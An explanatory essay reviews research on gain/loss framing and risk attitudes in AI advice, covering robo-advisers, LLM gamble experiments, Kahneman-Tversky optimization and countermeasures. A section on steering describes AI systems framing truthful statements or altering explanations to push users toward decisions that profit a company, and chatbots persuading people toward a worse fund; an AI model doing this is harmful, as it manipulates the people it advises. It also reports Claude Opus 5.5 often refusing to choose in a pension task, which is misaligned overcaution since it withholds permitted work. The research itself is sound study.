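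Rossi and Stephen Utkus also reported in 2024 that a large American robo-adviser benefited people who had managed their own investments by moving them toward index funds, lowering their fees and improving their returns relative to risk.

These results support automated advice but don't show whose risk attitude it should follow. Better diversification can reduce risk without reducing the expected return, and lower fees leave more money in every outcome. A cautious investor and a risk-neutral one can both accept these changes. The choice of risk attitude matters when a client has to give up expected return for safety, or when she wants to keep a losing investment that a better-diversified portfolio would replace.

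Agostino Capponi, Sveinn Ólafsson and Thaleia Zariphopoulou modeled how often a system should ask its clients about risk. Frequent questions keep a client's profile up to date, but they also pick up temporary reactions to the market. If clients become more cautious in a downturn, a system that follows their latest answers sells shares just when expected returns may be higher. In the model, the system achieves better returns relative to risk by partly counteracting this caution. But that policy assumes the caution is a bias. A client who has become afraid of losing her job may have good reason to take less risk, and she could give the same answers as one who is only upset by the news.

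A system could also point out the pattern in a person's choices and let her decide. *ABI Approach* (Ramos, Campos and Baião, 2024) presents a tool for managers who must either cancel a failing project or risk a larger loss by continuing. When a manager's choice fits the pattern of risk seeking for likely losses, the tool alerts her and explains the pattern in business terms. In an experiment with 193 people, Ramos and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the tool helped participants recognize when they were seeking risk.

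A similar tool could show the investor that holding her shares costs $500 more on average than selling, and that many people take such gambles to avoid a sure loss. She might then sell, or decide that a 5% chance of recovery is worth $500 to her. Ramos and colleagues did not examine whether people made better decisions after the alert.

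## Framing in advice given by AI systems

An AI system can truthfully frame the same recommendation as a gain or a loss. It could tell the investor with the failing shares that selling saves $1,000 she would probably lose by holding, or that selling makes her lose $9,000. A language model may also answer her differently depending on whether she mentions a 5% chance of recovery or a 95% chance of no recovery.

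### The same AI system, described by its successes or its errors

Few experiments present the same AI recommendation as a gain to some people and a loss to others, then compare how often each group accepts it and how good their decisions are. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) cites Lin and colleagues (2023) for the view that nobody had comprehensively examined gain-loss bias in computer-based settings. The closest experiments vary how they describe the AI system's accuracy to participants.

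In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system advised them on the first 60 images and made errors in only one direction, such as calling healthy tissue diseased. One group was told beforehand that the system was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy.

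Students who read about the errors followed wrong advice less often than students who read about the correct answers. They were also less likely to repeat the system's errors on 25 further images, which they classified alone. But people could do this task well without help, so distrusting the system did them little harm. Someone who ignored all advice would avoid the wrong advice too, so where an AI system knows more than its user, a designer would also need to count how often people reject correct advice.

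Earlier studies comparing the same two descriptions had mixed results. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues found that the wording changed how much people relied on an aid for spotting a letter among other letters. Kim and Song found no difference between the wordings in a desert-survival exercise, but people trusted the AI system less when told its accuracy in either form than when told nothing.

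*The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) varied the wording of the advice, but did not present the adviser as an AI system. In two experiments, with 38 and 74 people, players chose repeatedly between a green and a blue card. The adviser either told them to choose green and win a reward, or gave the same advice by warning that blue would bring a loss. Players relied more on the positive wording. A model fitted to their choices suggested that positive advice had more influence when they could win money, and negative advice when they could lose it, but the choices themselves did not consistently show this.

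After a warning about blue, the player still has to work out that she should choose green, which might explain why warnings had less influence. Relying on the advice was also not clearly a good idea. In the first experiment, the adviser was right 60% of the time and the better card won 70% of the time, so a player who knew which card was currently better should have ignored the adviser.

*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports that changing only how a task is framed can reduce people's reluctance to delegate it to an AI system.

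### How much wording can change a decision

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* shows that people's decisions only partly reflect even large differences in the content of advice. About 37% of the difference between its aggressive and conservative recommendations carried over to the final pension portfolios. Most participants (81%) revised their first choice, nearly all of them toward the recommendation, but they made only about half of the suggested change. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

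People's opinions of advice are a poor measure of its effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who discussed a donation with an AI chatbot, discussed it with another person, or received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

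Other changes in wording do affect decisions. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* compared neutral AI advice with a warmer, more personal version that acknowledged the person's point of view. The AI always contradicted the person's first answer. The warmer wording increased the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a right one (26.3% to 39.4%), but also from a right answer to a wrong one (24.2% to 32.3%).

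Whether such wording helps therefore depends on how often the person is right when the AI system disagrees with her. With these figures, it would improve accuracy if she was right in fewer than about 62% of such cases and reduce it if she was right more often. A company that measured only how often users accepted its advice would count switches from right answers to wrong ones as successes, along with switches from wrong to right.

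### Do language models show the fourfold pattern?

Some older language models show the fourfold pattern, while many newer ones stay close to expected value. The clearest test uses Oprea's lotteries and his riskless mirrors, which pay a lottery's average for certain. Horton, Filippas and Manning gave both to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised February 2026). Each lottery offered a gain or loss of $50, with a probability from 5% to 95%. In some prompts, they told the model it was very bad at math, average at math or a mathematical genius, and in others they gave it no such role.

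The models' valuations of lotteries and mirrors changed together. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku valued both above or below expected value in the directions of the fourfold pattern. The other three models mostly gave the expected value, but showed the pattern clearly when they were told in the prompt that they were very bad at math.

Horton and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence for Oprea's view that the pattern comes from complexity, not risk. They think confusion between mirrors and lotteries is an unlikely explanation, given the effect of the assigned role. But a model that imitates someone bad at math might also imitate that confusion, which Oprea's critics attribute to his human participants. Horton and colleagues accept that only data from people can settle the dispute.

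*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an expected-value maximizer. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often changed their choices depending on the order of the options, whether the gambles were framed as gains or losses, or whether they were asked to explain their answer.

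The study's measure of frame consistency can't test for the reflection effect, because it gives a perfect score to any model that always reverses its choice when gains become losses. Someone who maximizes expected value reverses because the better gain becomes the worse loss, but someone who shows the reflection effect also reverses. The fitted parameters don't settle the question either. For the human participants, γ was 0.79 under one version of prospect theory, which implies mild probability weighting, and 0.13 under another, which implies extreme weighting.

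Findings on loss aversion also conflict. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated loss-aversion factors between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, compared with about 2 for people. Auburn University's *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) reports that newer models were less susceptible to framing than older ones but much more averse to investment losses. The results may differ because models learned in training to respond differently to abstract gambles and investment questions.

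*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found a similar dependence on the subject. By Claude Sonnet 4's classification, 47% to 80% of answers about business, careers and sport contained expected-value calculations, compared with only 20% to 32% of those about military crises. In another test, o3 and GPT-4o gave free-form answers about two mathematically equivalent options, and 396 of the 400 answers described the options as equally good. A forced choice can therefore create an apparent preference that a free-form answer would not show.

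In one test from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that turns down a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of 9.5, which counts as risk neutral. The certainty equivalents were 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

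Claude Opus 5 was an exception. When choosing for a pension fund, it chose a certain return over a gamble with equal chances of a much higher or much lower one, although it acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average return. It argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

Some models also became more cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the same gamble was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol became more risk averse as the stakes rose, and for gambles worth $10 million on average it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk.

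All these gambles had even odds, so the results show a move toward risk neutrality only at those odds. Because the fourfold pattern's distinctive predictions concern unlikely outcomes, the results cannot show whether the newest models overvalue unlikely gains or gamble to avoid likely losses.

### A familiar problem and an edited one

A model's success on a well-known problem may not predict how it handles a new one. TypeSafe AI's Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.13.0 between September 30 and October 5, 2026, in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. They used an edited problem and the Asian disease problem, in which people tend to gamble more when outcomes are described as deaths than as lives saved. Both problems offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected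 value.

In the table, the probabilities in each frame are approximate and follow from the confidence that Jev reported.

| Problem | Probability given to the gamble, gain frame | Probability given to the gamble, loss frame | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 39% | +34 points |
| Edited | 31% | 21% | −11 points |

Jev chose the certain option in every response except 15 of the 500 to the original problem in the loss frame. Someone who looked only at its choices would conclude that framing hardly mattered.

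On the original disease problem, however, the probabilities moved in the same direction as people's choices do. If Jev had a general tendency to gamble when facing losses, they should have moved in that direction on the edited problem too. Textbooks and papers often reprint the disease problem along with people's usual answers, so a model could learn the human response to that problem without learning anything it would apply to other problems.

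Another test makes this more plausible. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original problem and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited version. On 30 more problems of this kind, it was wrong 54% of the time.

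Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Jev memorized the original. They also tested only one edited framing problem. On that problem, Jev was much less confident in the certain option even in the gain frame, so some detail of the story may explain the opposite shift.

Changes in probability can matter even when the preferred option stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of software that handles a customer's request automatically if the model gives automatic handling a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person.

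### When the question changes the advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take an action, such as starting a treatment, and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. The 240 scenarios covered health, money, careers and legal rights, and each stated the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B.

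The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini's answers changed most often (63%) and Qwen3-VL-235B's least often (22%). The answer switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. Usually, stating the chance of failure turned an "uncertain" into a "no", or a "yes" into an "uncertain". In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a question in the same words changed the answer only about 7% of the time, so chance variation explains little of the effect.

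The loss wording made the models less favorable to the risky action, which is almost the opposite of what the reflection effect would suggest. This is probably because the wording drew attention to the action's failures without describing the safe alternative as a loss. A designer therefore can't assume that "loss framing" always shifts choices in the same direction. For example, telling the investor that holding fails 95% of the time would probably encourage her to sell, while calling the sale a certain loss of $9,000 would probably encourage her to hold.

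Professional investors face the same problem when they use language models to evaluate funds. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested nine OpenAI models with 900 prompts each, covering ten investment scenarios. In one scenario, the researchers described a firm as having either kept 77% of its clients or lost 23% (EconoTimes, *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores*, 2026). Framing most strongly and consistently affected evaluations of client retention and of drawdowns, which are falls in value from an earlier peak.

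Irrelevant material can also affect financial advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to an investment. Positive images made models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed their estimates of the probability that it was good. A model can estimate the odds well and still give advice that depends on irrelevant context.

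### A training method that borrows from prospect theory

*Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026) describes a University of Florida study that found models' attitudes to risk differed significantly before and after training with human feedback. Experts who read records of the models' decisions also misjudged how much risk the models were taking.

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for training language models. KTO needs only a label that marks each answer as good or bad, whereas many other methods need pairs of answers and a label for the better one.

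KTO first measures how much more likely an answer y to a prompt x has become during training:

r = log(new model's probability of y given x / original model's probability of y given x).

It then gives the answer a value:

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if the answer is good,

v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if the answer is bad.

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reference point z measures how far the new model has moved from the original overall, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good and bad answers. Training minimizes the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for that type of answer. This makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

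Suppose z is 0 and β and both weights are 1. A good answer whose likelihood hasn't changed has a value of 0.50. Its value rises to 0.67 if it becomes twice as likely and to 0.80 if it becomes four times as likely. The second doubling adds less than the first, just as each further dollar gained adds less value in prospect theory.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses prospect theory's reference point and a value function that is concave above that point and convex below it. It replaces the power function from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper with a curve that levels off, and it omits probability weighting. KTO has one weight for good answers and another for bad ones. Each multiplies a whole curve, whereas the usual loss-aversion coefficient multiplies only the part below the reference point. The weights therefore set only how much bad answers count relative to good ones, and developers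 can use them to compensate for having many more examples of one kind.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO performed as well as or better than methods based on paired preferences in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This supports KTO as a training method, but it doesn't show that the resulting models follow prospect theory. The "gains" and "losses" in the formula are changes in the probability of an answer, not amounts of money. A model trained this way would learn to recommend gambles or sure amounts depending on which recommendations people had labeled good.

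### Steering people on purpose

A company that profits when the investor holds her shares could have its system call the sale a certain loss. If the company profits from sales, its system could stress the 95% chance that the price won't recover. Neither statement is false, so checking for factual errors would not reveal the steering.

The explanations that accompany an AI system's recommendations can also steer people's decisions. In 2024, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin fitted a model of how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then used it to alter explanations so that people would make particular decisions. The altered explanations worked whether the aim was to help or to harm, and people often noticed nothing unusual about them.

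A chatbot can strongly influence people's choices even when one option is plainly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people were significantly less effective.

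In one experiment, a chatbot had as much influence on people who learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice as on people who didn't. Disclosing a conflict of interest may therefore do little to protect users. The experiment tested persuasion in general, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from gain and loss wording.

### Which countermeasures work

The best-supported countermeasure for language models is to state both frames in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios.

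| Question given to the model | Advice changed with the frame |
|---|---|
| Chance of success or chance of failure | 34.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to work out the other probability and rely on the underlying odds | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

When the question stated both probabilities, the models changed their advice about as rarely as when they answered an identical question twice. CFA Institute similarly found that rewriting prompts by hand to include both positive and negative descriptions reduced framing effects the most, while explaining framing bias to the model did little. A separate language model that detected and rewrote biased prompts helped in most tests and would be faster than rewriting by hand, but it did not do better than people.

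Software can add a missing probability automatically, since a 5% chance of recovery always means a 95% chance of no recovery. It is harder to balance a description of the sale as $9,000 lost or $1,000 saved, because the software must first identify the reference point each description implies. Advice can also be consistent and still be bad. Stating both probabilities may not help with influences like Zheng's images, which changed choices but had little effect on the estimated odds.

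There is less evidence about what helps the people who receive the advice. Vicente and Matute told people either the AI system's accuracy or its error rate, but did not test the two together. In a second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the system's bias. A third experiment showed the limits of such warnings, because people who used the biased system still made more errors than people who worked alone.

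Jev's choices also depended on the order of the options. In one task, Jev chose between a program that eliminated one risk and another that reduced total harm by more. It chose the latter 99.6% of the time when it was listed second, but only 65.6% of the time when it was listed first. Averaging the probabilities from both orders would reduce this effect, but it would not remove the effect of framing. On the disease problem, the loss frame raised the probability of choosing the gamble by 32 percentage points in one order and 36 in the other.

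Stating frequencies, such as "5 in 100", has less support. A frequency also has a frame, because "5 in 100 recovered" draws attention to different companies than "95 in 100 did not". Mikaelson and colleagues described the same gamble in 37 ways, including wording such as "5 in 10 times". Even after excluding the most variable fifth of the results, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.86 tokens, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed.

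Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. People's choices then moved closer to expected value, but the leading AI models' choices moved further from it, especially those of conversational models. A display that helps a person could make a model's advice worse, so designers should test displays separately on people and models.

The experiments on feedback frequency found that showing people the combined result of many gambles can make them more willing to accept favorable ones. But a combined result would mislead the investor, because he or she can sell these shares only once.

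User satisfaction is an unreliable way to choose between these designs. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight styles of advice on 98 people who were judging whether claims were true. People most liked advice that offered loosely related context, but direct answers and step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy the most. Each style covered only five claims, so the ranking is tentative.
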